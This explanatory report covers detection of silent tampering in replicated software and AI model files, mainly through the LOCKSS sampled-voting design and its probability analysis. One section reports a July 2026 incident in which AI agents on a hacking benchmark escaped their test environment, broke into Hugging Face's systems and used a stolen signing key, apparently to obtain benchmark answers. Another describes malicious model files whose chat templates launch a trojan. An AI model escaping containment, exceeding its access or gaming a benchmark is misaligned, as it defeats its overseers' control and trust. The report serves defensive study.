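# Detecting silent tampering with replicated model weights and software files

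## Silent tampering and why copies can reveal it

Silent tampering is a deliberate change to a stored file that triggers no error and that nobody reports. Software packages and released AI models are exposed to it because most people who run them never look inside. If several parties hold copies of the same file, they can compare them, and an altered copy will usually stand out. In 1999, libraries began testing an automated version of this idea on electronic journals in a project called LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"). *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) presents a redesign of the system designed to withstand deliberate attack. How well the method would work for AI models is an open question, because their files are far larger than journals, they exist in many legitimate versions, and many people download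 them from the same host.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where the public downloads AI models and datasets. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, as OpenAI later described in a technical report. Hugging Face published its first account on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were.

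Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (web applications that users host on the site). It makes a stronger claim about the software the company builds itself, calling its container images and published packages "verified clean". A search for tampering can miss it if the logs are incomplete or the people searching them overlook something. Verification requires comparing files with a reference, but the company did not say what reference it used. It also did not give outsiders a list of digests, the short fingerprints people use to check files.

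Hugging Face published more detail on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the attacker, and the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to hold benchmark challenges and solutions. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a reading of the report by the IT company noze, says that the agents gained write access to Hugging Face's source code through a compromised GitHub App and opened a pull request (a proposal to change code) to probe the build system. It adds that reviewers found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, and that the published images and packages matched the expected digests. *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis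 by the security vendor Delinea, also says that no change reached users. But noze and Delinea both relied on Hugging Face's report, so their agreement does not add a second source. The digest comparison that noze describes also covers only Hugging Face's own images and packages. The noze article repeats the finding that the hosted models were unaffected, but mentions no digest comparison for them.

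Outside investigators mostly studied evidence of what the agents did, which is a separate task from checking the files on the site. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another and about 1,300 transcripts of their runs. It cautioned that its data missed a small part of the activity. A threat-intelligence team retrieved 510 objects that the agents had stored in two public repositories, but the team reported in *Dead drops in public* (2026), a sponsored article in SC Media, that the uploads spanned only about eight and a half hours of a roughly 108-hour campaign.

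An outsider could do a small part of that job alone. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. Someone who had downloaded a model before then and kept the file could download it again and compare the two. If they matched, the site was still serving that person the same file as before. For a model they had never saved, they had to trust the company or find someone else's old copy. A digest from the site would have been weak evidence, because it would have come from the company whose systems were in doubt.

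Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents altered a model. They were trying to get the benchmark's answers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents had set every destructive cloud command to only simulate its effect. An intruder with the same access but different aims might not have been so careful.

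### Artifacts, replicas, digests and signatures

An artifact is a digital file, or a fixed set of files, that its publisher intends to stay unchanged. Version 2.1 of a software package is an artifact, and so is a released model. Version 2.2 of the package is a new artifact, so it need not match version 2.1. A weight file is the part of a model release that stores the numerical parameters learned in training. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each has 16 gigabytes of weight files. A replica is one holder's copy of an artifact. If a university downloads those 16 gigabytes, it holds one replica and the hosting site holds another.

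Sending 16 gigabytes across a network to compare them byte by byte is slow, so holders compare digests. A digest is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which turns input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so holders can treat matching digests as proof that the files are identical.

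The digest changes even when the alteration leaves the model working. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, describes model files on Hugging Face to which attackers had appended a Windows program after the weights. Software that runs such models does not read that far, so the model loaded and chatted as usual. The attackers had also edited the template that formats conversations, so that each reply opened with a command to extract the program and start it. The researcher who found these files had examined 3.27 million public repositories and identified five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The altered files would have passed a test of whether the model loads and runs, but their digests would not have matched those of the clean releases.

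A plain digest is weak proof that somebody still has a file, because a holder can compute it once, save it and keep sending it for years after the file has decayed or someone has replaced it. A nonce, a fresh random value that the holder must include in the hash, prevents this. If the questioner sends 7319 (a real nonce is much longer), the holder has to compute the digest of 7319 followed by the whole file, so the old digest is useless. Voters in LOCKSS must answer a fresh challenge of this kind each time, so they cannot prepare their votes in advance. A correct answer proves only that the holder can access the right bytes. A dishonest holder may keep a clean copy for answering challenges and give its users a different one, and Maniatis and colleagues assume an adversary with perfect copies of both.

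A digital signature ties a file to its publisher. The publisher computes it from the file's digest and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a laboratory signs a weight file and a mirror site then changes one byte, the check fails. This protection depends on the private key staying secret. The credentials that the agents took from Hugging Face included a signing key. Delinea recounts that they used it to issue themselves valid identity tokens until Hugging Face replaced it. That key signed logins, not model releases, but a thief with a publisher's release key could sign an altered model in the same way.

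### The reference problem

If two holders compare digests and find that they differ, at least one of the replicas has changed, but the comparison doesn't show which. To find out, the holders need a reference outside the two copies that establishes what the file should be.

An older copy can be less accurate than a newer one. On 28 July Forlini printed out Hugging Face's technical report to read on the train. The next day the company edited its post, without announcing the change, to make clear that Modal, a cloud provider whose customer's account the agents had used as a base, had not itself suffered a break-in. Her printout would presumably lack that correction. Comparing it with the web page would reveal the edit, but the web page would be the more accurate version.

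A publisher's signature can serve as the reference, and so can a public record of the digest made on the day of release. LOCKSS had neither. Journal publishers in 2003 did not sign what they distributed or list the files that made up an issue, and the software that collected the pages was unreliable. Maniatis and colleagues assumed for their analysis that the publisher could no longer be consulted. They rejected storing digests on write-once discs because such discs fail at least as often as hard drives. They also ruled out private keys because they thought a secret that has to last for decades would probably leak.

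Only the agreement of the holders remained. In their view, the best available guarantee of authenticity is that many libraries obtained the material independently and still agree about it. That argument depends mostly on the copies being independent. Nine libraries that each fetched a journal from its publisher, and now hold identical copies, are strong evidence against a tenth whose copy differs. If eight of the nine copied theirs from the ninth, their agreement is evidence of little more than what the ninth held at the time. Relying on agreement alone is also harder to justify for a recent AI model than for an orphaned journal, because the laboratory that released the model usually still exists and can publish a digest or a signature.

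### What a comparison among holders can see

Four kinds of event can leave someone with a wrong file. The table shows what ten holders of the same weight file would see in each case if they compared plain digests.

| What happened | What the ten holders see |
|---|---|
| A disk fault corrupts one copy | Nine digests alike, one different |
| Someone deliberately alters one copy | Nine digests alike, one different |
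| Someone makes the same alteration to four copies | Six digests alike, and four others alike |
| Someone alters the file at its source, before anybody copies it | Ten digests alike |

A disk fault and a deliberate edit to one copy look the same. The difference hardly matters for restoring the file, because the holder of the mismatched copy can fetch a fresh one from one of the other nine holders, as LOCKSS peers do automatically. But whoever runs the machine needs to know the cause, since they may need a new disk or may have an intruder. To find out, someone has to examine the bytes that differ. A deliberate edit will generally leave a file that still works.

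When several copies contain the same alteration, the holders can tell that something is wrong, but a six-to-four majority is a poor way to decide which version is right. If the alteration spreads to nine of ten copies, the one intact copy looks like the damaged one, and a holder that repairs its copy automatically will overwrite a good file with a bad one. Rules for how many holders to ask, and for when to stop and call in a person, exist largely to prevent that.

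Comparing copies cannot reveal a change made before publication. If the agents in July had altered one of Hugging Face's packages before the company published it, every user would have received the same altered package and every digest would have matched. Detecting such a change requires evidence from outside the set of copies, such as an independent rebuild from the source code.

People who copied a file before it was altered at the source can detect the change by comparing their copy with the current version. Snyk reports that in March 2026 an attacker rewrote 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, an add-on that runs a popular security scanner inside automated build systems. A version tag is a label, such as a release number, that points to a particular state of the code. The malicious code stole secrets and then ran the real scan, so nothing seemed wrong. Anyone who had saved the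 earlier code could have seen that the same tag now pointed to different code, but a build system that fetches the code afresh on every run has no earlier copy to compare. Similarly, if an intruder altered a popular model on a hosting site, all new downloads would be identical, so detecting the change by comparison would require an older copy.

Lookalike uploads are a separate problem, because the attacker publishes a malicious file under a familiar-sounding name instead of altering an existing one. In October 2026, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that researchers had found 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face posing as small versions of the language model Qwen2, with more than 32,000 downloads. People who downloaded the same lookalike have identical copies with matching digests, so they needed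 to check who the publisher was rather than compare files.

### Coherent and incoherent damage

Random damage is incoherent, meaning that it changes each copy differently. A 16-gigabyte weight file has 128 billion bits. If a fault flips one random bit in each of two copies, the chance that the two end up identical is one in 128 billion. Three holders with failing disks will therefore almost certainly have three different corrupted files, and no other holder's copy will match any of them.

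An attacker who wants to replace a file across many holders needs to plant the same wrong version everywhere. Suppose the attacker corrupted eight of ten copies, each in a different way. The two intact copies would still match each other, while anyone who fetched a replacement from one of the other eight would find that no other holder's copy matched it. If the eight false copies were identical, the two intact copies would appear to be the corrupted ones.

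Maniatis and colleagues call this goal stealth modification. The attacker wants as many honest libraries as possible to hold the false version before any of them raises an alarm. A library that has accepted the false version votes for it in good faith, which helps the attacker. But that library can also expose the attack, because it doesn't hide the false version when necessary, as the attacker's own machines do.

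To reach a majority, the attacker has to pass through a stage at which both versions have many holders. Random faults almost never produce that stage. If each of ten copies independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt when they are compared, the chance that four or more are corrupt is about one in 500,000. The designers of LOCKSS describe the divided states as a moat around the good ones, which the system almost never enters unless someone is attacking it. LOCKSS therefore acts automatically on a lopsided vote but raises an alarm for a human when the vote is divided.

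A divided vote can still have an innocent cause, since one faulty program running at many sites may damage their copies in the same way. The LOCKSS analysis assumes that the libraries run several independently written versions of the software, which limits such common faults. Some attackers also don't need the altered copies to match. Someone who only wants to destroy a file can fill each copy with different rubbish, and someone who wants to deceive the users of a single holder has to alter only that holder's copy. Comparing that copy with the others will easily expose the change, provided the holder does this before its users load the file.

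## How a sampled vote among holders works

### Libraries, unsigned journals and the first polls

A library that bought a paper journal owned its copies, whatever later happened to the publisher. When journals moved to the web, a subscription bought only access to the publisher's copy, and a library could lose that access if it stopped paying, if the publisher closed or if someone ran the website badly. *Permanent Web Publishing* (Rosenthal and Reich, 2000) described a way to give libraries their own copies again. David Rosenthal of Sun Microsystems Laboratories and Vicky Reich of Stanford University Libraries had founded the LOCKSS project at Stanford in 1999, according to its *History*.

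Rosenthal and Reich adapted the way libraries already protected paper journals. Libraries bought many copies, kept them in many places and lent one when another library lost its own. In the online version, each library would run a cheap PC that collected new issues from the publisher's website and never deleted them. Readers would see the publisher's page when it was available and the library's copy otherwise. They estimated that a $600 machine could hold five years of the largest journal that Stanford's HighWire Press put online, for about a tenth of the subscription price.

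Engineers had long known how to make a group of computers agree even when some were faulty. In the classic method, the computers hold an election, and a group of four can tolerate one faulty member. But someone has to decide who belongs to the group and manage its members closely, and nobody has that authority over the world's libraries. The libraries had a surplus of copies, possibly hundreds, so Rosenthal and Reich replaced the election with something closer to an opinion poll. Asking a sample of holders takes less work than asking all of them, and it usually gives the same answer.

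In the first version, a machine that had not checked part of its collection for a while broadcast a call to the others. The call named the material and included a random string. There was no register of voters, so any machine that held the material could vote. To do so, it waited for a random time, added a random string of its own, hashed both strings together with the content, and broadcast the result. Every machine that received the votes compared them with its own copy, and a machine on the losing side treated its copy as damaged and in need of repair.

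More than 50 libraries tested this version between 2000 and 2002. By 2003, Maniatis and colleagues had concluded that it would not scale to many more libraries and that their first draft of a replacement was too easy to attack. A poll that anyone can join also lets an attacker with a thousand machines cast a thousand votes. In the redesign they published that year, the holder that calls the poll chooses the voters at random, communicates with each one privately, and is the only one to act on the result.

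### No long-term secrets and no hurry

The rule against long-term secrets comes from Maniatis and colleagues' distrust of private keys. Libraries can protect a journal by holding many copies and comparing them, but every extra copy of a private key is another chance for it to leak. LOCKSS machines therefore have no permanent cryptographic identity. They identify one another only by network address and make new keys for every poll.

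The team gave a more practical reason when it revised the design again in 2005. In *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues explain that a library needs the publisher's permission to keep a copyrighted journal, and that publishers become reluctant to give it if they also have to sign their content. They accept that signatures could reduce the work of checking where they exist, but argue that libraries would still need polls as a fallback because a key might leak without warning.

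The second unusual principle is that nothing has to happen quickly. A preservation system exists to prevent change, so checks can take hours and run only every few months with little harm. The designers used this slack to slow attackers down. Each holder calls polls on its own schedule, so an attacker who wants to plant a false version through the voting system has to wait for the victim to call one, regardless of how much computing power the attacker has.

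The slow schedule also made the system affordable. Maniatis and colleagues considered a PC that cost less than $1,000 and held 210 yearly volumes of a very large journal. If the PC checked each volume every three months and spent half its time voting in other libraries' polls, it had about five hours for each poll of its own, enough to invite about 17 voters.

The remaining principles assume that a powerful attacker will eventually turn up. Holders ignore others' reports of a voter's past behaviour, because an attacker could behave well in many unimportant polls and then cheat in an important one. They choose voters and polling dates at random so that nobody can plan around them. The normal polling procedure also raises an alarm when a vote is divided, without separate software to watch for intruders.

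### Calling the poll

In LOCKSS, a peer is a participating machine, and an artifact is one year's run of a journal. For every artifact it holds, a peer keeps two lists of other peers. The reference list contains those the peer has recently dealt with, and the software updates it after each poll. The friends list contains peers at institutions that the library knows, and a person maintains it. A new peer starts by copying its friends list into its reference list.

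The peer also keeps a timer for each artifact. In the simulations by Maniatis and colleagues, the timer runs for about three months, with some random variation. When it expires, the peer becomes a poller. It generates a random number to identify the poll and picks 20 peers at random from its reference list. These 20 are the inner circle, and only their votes decide the result.

The poller then sets up an encrypted channel with each invited peer using a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The two computers exchange public numbers from which both can derive the same secret key, but an eavesdropper who sees the numbers cannot. Both discard the key after the poll. The exchange proves that whoever replied can receive messages at the address the poller invited, but not which library is at the other end. If the poller receives two conflicting replies from one address, it can't tell which is genuine, so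 it drops that peer from the poll.

Each invited peer answers yes or no and includes a random number, called a challenge. A peer that is busy with another poll says no, but exchanges dummy messages with the poller until the poll ends so that someone watching the encrypted traffic cannot count the real voters. If fewer than ten peers accept, the poller invites more. For each peer that accepts, the poller performs a slow calculation based on the poll's number and the peer's challenge, and sends the result as proof of effort. Calling polls just to waste other libraries' time therefore takes a lot of computation.

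### Casting a vote

After checking this proof, the voter hashes its replica in rounds, each covering twice as much of the file as the one before. The first round depends on the poll's number and the challenge, and every later round depends on the output of the previous one, so the voter cannot start hashing before the poll starts.

These fresh values serve as the nonce, so a machine can't vote with a digest it saved when the journal arrived. If it could, an intruder could rewrite an article and leave the saved digest unchanged, and the machine would keep voting for the original text while showing readers the new one.

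The software that libraries actually run uses two nonces. The poller supplies one and the voter adds another, according to the technical documentation of CLOCKSS, an archive of scholarly publications that uses LOCKSS software. Two voters with identical files therefore send different hashes, and the poller has to hash its own copy again to check each one. This takes time, but it forces the poller to read its own file. If the poller relied on a saved digest of its replica, it could miss damage to that replica.

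Before voting, each inner-circle peer in the 2003 design nominates ten peers from its own reference list. The poller removes any it already knows and invites the same number of each voter's remaining nominees to vote in an outer circle, so no single voter can fill that circle with its own candidates. Outer-circle peers do the same work as inner-circle peers, but their votes do not affect the result. The poller uses the outer circle to find new holders and check whether they have the right file before relying on them. In the simulations, the poller invites enough newcomers to bring its reference list up to 60 peers.

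### Counting and repairing

The poller checks each vote by repeating the voter's calculation on its own replica. If the proof of effort in a vote is wrong, the vote is invalid, and the poller removes the voter from its reference list. A valid vote counts as agreement if every hash matches and as disagreement otherwise. Each vote is based on different random values, so the poller can't compare one vote with another. If twelve voters disagree with it, the poller can't yet determine whether they all hold the same version or different ones.

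It then counts the valid votes from the inner circle. It needs a quorum, Q, which the simulations set at ten. The agreement threshold, D, is the largest minority that the poller will tolerate, and the simulations set it at three. If V is the number of valid votes, there are three possible results:

- At least V − D votes agree with the poller. This is a landslide win, and the poller keeps its copy.
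- No more than D votes agree with it. This is a landslide loss, and the poller assumes that its copy is damaged.
- The number of agreeing votes lies between these limits. The poll is inconclusive, and the poller raises an alarm.

If a poll gets fewer than ten valid votes, it is inconclusive and the poller immediately calls another. If the poller goes several polling intervals without reaching this quorum, it alerts its operator.

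After a landslide loss, the poller picks one of the inner-circle voters that disagreed with it and asks for a copy of the file. It hashes the copy with the same random values that the supplier used for its vote. If the result does not match the vote, the poller discards the copy and removes the supplier from its reference list. Without this check, an attacker's machine could vote for the true version and then send a false one. The check holds a voter to the version it chose before the poller asked for a copy. A faulty disk at an honest library can also cause a mismatch, and the poller responds the same way.

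The supplier, in turn, sends a copy only if the poller once cast an agreeing vote in a poll that the supplier had called on the same artifact, which showed that the poller had the content at the time. A library can therefore use a repair to replace a journal it has lost, but not to obtain one it never had. Publishers would probably not have accepted a system that gave their journals to non-subscribers. The rule also discourages freeloading, because a library that never votes in other libraries' polls cannot get repairs from them.

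Once it has the new copy, the poller checks the disagreeing votes again. It can't determine before this check whether the other voters hold the same version. The repair has worked if the recount produces a landslide win, but the poller raises the alarm if the vote is divided.

After a successful poll, the poller updates its reference list. It removes every inner-circle voter that disagreed with the final version, then enough randomly chosen inner-circle voters that agreed to bring the number removed to ten. It adds the outer-circle peers that voted for the final version, along with a few entries from its friends list to make the reference list harder for an attacker to fill. It also drops any peer that has not voted in its last four polls. Removing some voters that agreed prevents any peer from earning a permanent place by behaving well for a while.

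### One poll with three possible outcomes

Suppose a university library calls a poll on one volume of a journal. It invites 20 peers, of which six are busy and 14 send valid votes. The table shows how results are classified under the simulation settings for this poll, for a poll that just reaches a quorum, and for a poll in which all 20 peers send valid votes.

| Valid votes | Agreeing votes for a landslide win | Agreeing votes for an inconclusive poll | Agreeing votes for a landslide loss |
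|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 to 10 | 4 to 6 | 0 to 3 |
| 14 | 11 to 14 | 4 to 10 | 0 to 3 |
| 20 | 17 to 20 | 4 to 16 | 0 to 3 |

D is a fixed number of votes, so the majority the poller requires rises with turnout, from 70% when ten vote (7 of 10) to 85% when twenty vote (17 of 20).

If 13 voters agree with the library and one disagrees, the library has won by a landslide. It keeps its file and sets the timer for another three months or so. It removes the voter that disagreed and nine of the 13 that agreed from its reference list. It does not tell the voter that disagreed that its file is different. That voter will discover the problem when it calls its own poll.

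Now suppose a disk fault has scrambled a page of the poller's copy. All 14 voters disagree with it, 13 because they hold the correct file and one because it has a disk fault of its own. The poller asks one of them for a repair. It will probably get a good copy, and then the recount is 13 to one in the poller's favour. If it asks the library with the other faulty disk, the copy it receives will match that library's vote and pass the first check. But no other vote will match, so the poller still loses by a landslide and asks another voter.

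In the third case, eight voters agree and six disagree. The poller changes nothing and raises an alarm. Someone at the library then has to contact the other institutions, compare the files and work out why they differ. If they find a machine that an attacker has taken over, its owner can repair it. If the machines with bad copies belong to institutions that nobody can identify, or that refuse to help, the library blocks them from future polls.

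The poller follows the same steps when the voters are wrong. If an attacker controls 11 of the 14 voters and votes for a false version, a poller with an intact file gets only three agreeing votes. It treats its own copy as damaged, requests a repair from one of the attacker's machines, and replaces a good file with a bad one. The new file matches the supplier's vote and wins the recount, so the poller raises no alarm. The method is safe only if such a sample is very unlikely.

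A poll can also come too late. If someone alters a library's file at a random moment, the library's next poll is about six weeks away on average. The poll took nearly six hours in the simulations, which assumed 20 voters and a file that takes two minutes to hash. Libraries can tolerate this delay because a good copy will eventually replace the bad one. But a company that downloads a model on Monday and starts using it on Tuesday would need to call a poll before loading the file.

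### How the poll changed in 2005

The 2003 poll worked only if enough voters were free at the same time. An attacker with about 50 machines could keep enough voters busy to stop a network of 1,000 from checking and repairing its files. In the 2005 design by Giuli and colleagues, the poller instead spends most of the three months collecting votes one at a time. If a peer is busy, the poller asks another and tries the first one again later. Peers also limit how many invitations they consider from strangers and from peers that have taken more votes than they have given.

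In the later, simpler version of the vote, the poller sends a nonce, and the voter hashes the nonce followed by the file, recording the running hash at the end of each block. The poller can then see where a difference begins and request a replacement for that block instead of the whole file. Voters send their nominations for the outer circle with their votes. After the count, the poller sends each voter a receipt proving that the poller did the work of checking the vote, because an attacker might otherwise request votes that take a lot of computation to produce and then discard them.

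Pollers may also ask for repairs they do not need, which Giuli and colleagues call frivolous repairs. A peer that agrees to vote must be prepared to supply a few blocks, and the poller marks it down if it refuses. This makes it harder for a peer to vote and then withhold repairs from a particular victim.

A poll still needed ten votes, tolerated three dissenters and took place about every three months. But the result no longer reflects everyone's files at a single moment. A vote cast in January reflects the voter's file in January, even if the poller does not count it until March. The poller hashes its own file during the count, so the check of its own copy is still up to date.

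### The networks that run today

LOCKSS released its production software in April 2004 and has been part of Stanford Libraries' digital library group since 2016. In June 2024, LOCKSS reported that its original network, now called the Global LOCKSS Network, had 80 libraries that together could preserve 13,200 journals and serials and 23,600 books. Each library collects its material directly from the publisher's website, using an internet address that belongs to its own subscription, which keeps the copies independent.

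*Architectural choices in LOCKSS networks* describes the global network as open and CLOCKSS as closed. Libraries now join the open network as paying members, with annual fees from $26 to $17,295 depending on budget and location. A non-profit consortium of publishers and libraries manages CLOCKSS. The CLOCKSS documentation, which appears to date from about 2014, describes 12 machines that identify one another with certificates and accept no outside connections. Because an attacker cannot add new members, CLOCKSS left out the defences against fake identities.

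Using certificates departs from the rule against long-term secrets, because every certificate depends on a private key. This is probably sensible for a consortium of 12, whose members know one another and can replace a stolen key. The small membership also limits the sample, since a CLOCKSS poller has at most 11 others to ask and could never invite 20.

Each CLOCKSS machine polled the others on a given artifact about every 100 days. With 12 machines polling at different times, one of them checked its copy roughly every eight days. Over 59 days, the LOCKSS team recorded more than 40,000 completed polls, and the great majority showed complete agreement. According to the documentation, the exceptions were mainly due to machines that were still collecting material and so held different parts of it. These figures are good evidence that the polls work in everyday use, but they do not show how the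 system would cope with an attacker.

CLOCKSS also demonstrated a repair for its auditors. The team set up five machines with artificial content, damaged one file on the first machine and had that machine call a poll. The other four votes disagreed with it about that file, so it fetched a new copy from one of the voters, and the recount showed complete agreement. In another run, access to the content was restricted, and the voters sent repairs only because they had agreed with the poller before the damage. At the time, the LOCKSS team was also studying polls that would check the voters' copies as well as the poller's, which could address the problem that a voter with a bad copy is not notified.

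LOCKSS's *Networks* lists six networks besides the global one. They preserve material such as local history in Alabama and Michigan, Canadian government information, Brazilian electronic documents, and theses and research data from several countries. CLOCKSS is not on the list, so there are at least eight networks. Some are small. SAFE, the network for theses and research data, holds material from seven institutions, so it could not reach a quorum of ten if each ran a single machine. Giuli and colleagues allowed for this by describing the quorum as a setting that each application can change.

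The software's long replacement is still under way, and LOCKSS lists version 1.79 as a current release alongside a test version of 2.0. LOCKSS's *Release Notes* (2026) date the second beta of 2.0 to 13 July 2026 and describe tools for moving a library's holdings from the old system. Both versions use plug-ins, which are small packages of rules and code that adapt the software to a particular publisher's site. According to LOCKSS, a plug-in can put content into a standard form for the audit and give some poll results more weight than others.

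The operators of a LOCKSS network sign its plug-ins with a private key, another secret they have to protect over time. An attacker who stole the key and gained access to the server that distributes the plug-ins might change how every machine in the network collects and hashes its files. The machines could then keep agreeing on the wrong content.

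## Setting the sample size, the agreement threshold and the alarm

### The counting rule and its middle band

A LOCKSS poller with V valid votes wins by a landslide if at least V − D of them agree with its own file, and loses by a landslide if at most D agree. Any result in between raises an alarm. The rule applies only when V is at least the quorum, Q. V must also be more than twice D, or the same result could count as both a win and a loss. With a quorum of ten, D can therefore be at most four.

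With 20 votes and D = 3, any result from 4 to 16 agreeing votes raises an alarm. A simple majority vote has no alarm range, so a library with nine agreeing votes would replace its file and one with 11 would keep it, without alerting anyone.

Suppose one third of a network's 1,000 peers are malign. A random sample of 20 voters will contain at least 11 malign peers about 3.8% of the time. If each of the 667 loyal peers calls a poll every three months and a simple majority decides the result, the attacker could replace about 25 good files per quarter without raising an alarm. Under the LOCKSS rule, the attacker needs 17 of the 20 votes and would wait about 130 years on average for the first success.

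The middle band also catches a false version that has already spread. A loyal library that has accepted the false file votes for it in every later poll. If 10% of the peers have accepted it, a healthy library's 20-vote poll has a 13% chance of including at least four of them, enough to raise an alarm. At 20%, the chance is 59%. These figures assume that the attacker's own machines all vote for the true version to stay hidden.

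The attacker will also struggle to keep a library on the false version. When that library calls its next poll, most of the voters will probably hold the true file. If the malign voters support the false version, the vote will usually split and the library will raise an alarm. If they support the true one, the library will lose by a landslide and fetch a good copy. To avoid both outcomes, the attacker needs another sample as lopsided as the first.

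*Enhancing the LOCKSS Digital Preservation Technology* (Rosenthal, Vargas and colleagues, 2015) describes the repair rule more loosely. It says a poller treats its content as damaged if a majority of voters disagree with it, and mentions no margin. If the production software worked exactly as described, it would lose much of this protection. But the article also covers collecting web pages and giving readers access to them, so it may omit a margin that the software uses. It still lists detecting non-random changes at several machines among the purposes of polling.

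### When a false version wins without an alarm

Maniatis and colleagues give three conditions for silently replacing a healthy poller's file, where M is the number of malign voters in the sample and L is the number of loyal ones.

- M + L ≥ Q: there are enough votes for the poller to draw a conclusion.
- M > L: the malign voters are in the majority.
- L ≤ D: there are too few loyal voters to make the poll inconclusive.

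With Q = 10 and D = 3, the second condition follows from the other two, because a sample of at least ten with no more than three loyal voters has at least seven malign ones.

The simulated attacker knows L, Q and D exactly, and votes for the false version only when all three conditions hold. A real attacker would have to estimate these values, and a wrong guess could set off the alarm. The attack also requires the victim to fetch its replacement from one of the attacker's machines. Pollers request repairs only from peers whose polls they have voted in, so the attacker must have called polls beforehand.

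Maniatis and colleagues studied these attacks by simulation, but the odds for a single poll follow from the conditions. Let p be the malign share of the pool from which the poller draws its voters. If each vote has the same independent chance p of being malign, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly L loyal votes out of V:

C(V, L) × (1 − p)^L × p^(V − L)

C(V, L) is the number of ways to choose L items from V. The chance of a silent overturn is the sum of the results for L = 0 through D.

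For ten votes, D = 3 and p = 1/3, the four terms are 1, 20, 180 and 960, each divided by 3^10, or 59,049. They add up to 1,161/59,049, or about 2%. The table gives the result for other numbers of votes, all with D = 3.

| Valid votes | One third of the pool malign | Half of the pool malign |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 17% |
| 12 | 0.39% | 7.3% |
| 14 | 0.07% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 0.00028% (2.8 in a million) | 0.13% |

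### The risk of accepting a bare quorum

Polls with ten votes and polls with 20 both meet the quorum, but when a third of the pool is malign, an overturn is about 7,000 times more likely with ten votes than with 20. If every poll in the network of 1,000 peers stopped at ten votes, the attacker could replace about 13 files per quarter without triggering an alarm.

Low turnout can be worse than the formula suggests, because the peers that reply may not be typical of those invited. Loyal peers are sometimes busy, while a well-equipped attacker can always answer. Suppose a poller invites 13 loyal peers and seven malign ones. If ten of the loyal peers are busy, the poller gets three loyal votes and seven malign ones, and the attacker can overturn the poll even though only 35% of the invited peers were malign. An attacker can also bias the sample by getting more of its machines onto the poller's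 reference list.

A network that uses this method should therefore choose its quorum based on the risk it would accept in its smallest valid poll. Results from well-attended polls are a poor guide to that risk. Raising the quorum from 10 to 14 would cut the chance of an overturn from 2% to 0.07% in the one-third case. But more polls would then fail for lack of votes, which would also make it easier for an attacker to stop the network from checking its files.

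More votes also take more computation. In the 2003 simulations, where a file takes two minutes to hash, each voter adds about 17 minutes of computation for the poller, so going from ten votes to 20 adds nearly three hours. The extra time is worthwhile for a journal that a library checks every three months.

The threshold could also be a percentage. Giuli and colleagues give 80% as an example of a landslide, although their simulations still allow three dissenting votes. An 80% rule would tolerate two dissenters out of ten and four out of 20. With a third of the pool malign, the chance of a silent overturn would be 0.34% with ten votes and 0.0025% with 20. The percentage rule is safer than the fixed threshold at low turnout, where the fixed threshold is weakest, but less safe at high turnout.

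### Sampling from a small pool

The binomial formula assumes that drawing one malign voter does not affect the chance of drawing another. This is nearly true if the pool is much larger than the sample. In a small pool, every malign voter the poller draws leaves fewer to draw, and the hypergeometric formula takes this into account. If a pool of S peers includes G loyal ones, the chance of exactly L loyal votes out of V is:

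C(G, L) × C(S − G, V − L) / C(S, V)

As before, adding the results for L from 0 to D gives the chance of an overturn.

In the simulations, a LOCKSS reference list holds about 60 peers, so a sample of 20 is a third of the list. If exactly 20 of the 60 are malign, the chance of a silent overturn with 20 votes is about three in a billion, a thousand times lower than the binomial result. With ten votes, the chance is 1.2%, compared with a binomial result of 2.0%.

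The lower figures apply only if we know the number of malign peers on that particular list. If we know only that a third of a large network is malign, the binomial figure applies. The number of malign peers varies by chance from list to list, and the libraries whose lists contain more than average account for most of the risk. Averaged over many random lists, the risk is roughly the binomial figure.

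In a very small network, the binomial formula can show a risk of silent overturn where none exists. Suppose a network has 12 machines, as CLOCKSS does, with Q = 10 and D = 3. A poller has 11 others to ask. If four of those are malign and ten peers vote, the formula gives a 3.2% chance of a silent overturn. The true chance is zero, because an overturn would need seven malign votes and only four machines are malign.

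### Raising or lowering the threshold

A lower D makes a silent overturn harder, but fewer damaged copies are then enough to raise an alarm. The table shows both effects. The overturn columns assume that a third of the pool is malign. The alarm column assumes 1,000 peers and no attacker, with random damage to each peer's file once every five years and a 20-vote poll at each peer every three months.

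| D | Silent overturn, 20 votes | Silent overturn, 10 votes | False alarms across the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 85 million | 0.04% | about one a day |
| 2 | 1 in 4.4 million | 0.34% | about one a week |
| 3 | 1 in 350,000 | 2.0% | about one every two months |
| 4 | 1 in 40,000 | 7.7% | about one every 27 months |

The alarm figures are rough estimates. If a peer's file is damaged once every five years and stays damaged for about six weeks, until the next poll repairs it, the peer holds a damaged file about 2.5% of the time. The binomial formula gives the chance that more than D of the 20 voters hold damaged files at once.

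At D = 4, a network would have few false alarms, but a ten-vote poll would effectively be a simple majority vote, raising an alarm only on a five-five tie. At D = 1, false alarms would be so frequent that staff would soon learn to ignore all alarms. A low D also makes it easier to cause false alarms deliberately, because D + 1 false votes are enough to prevent a landslide win.

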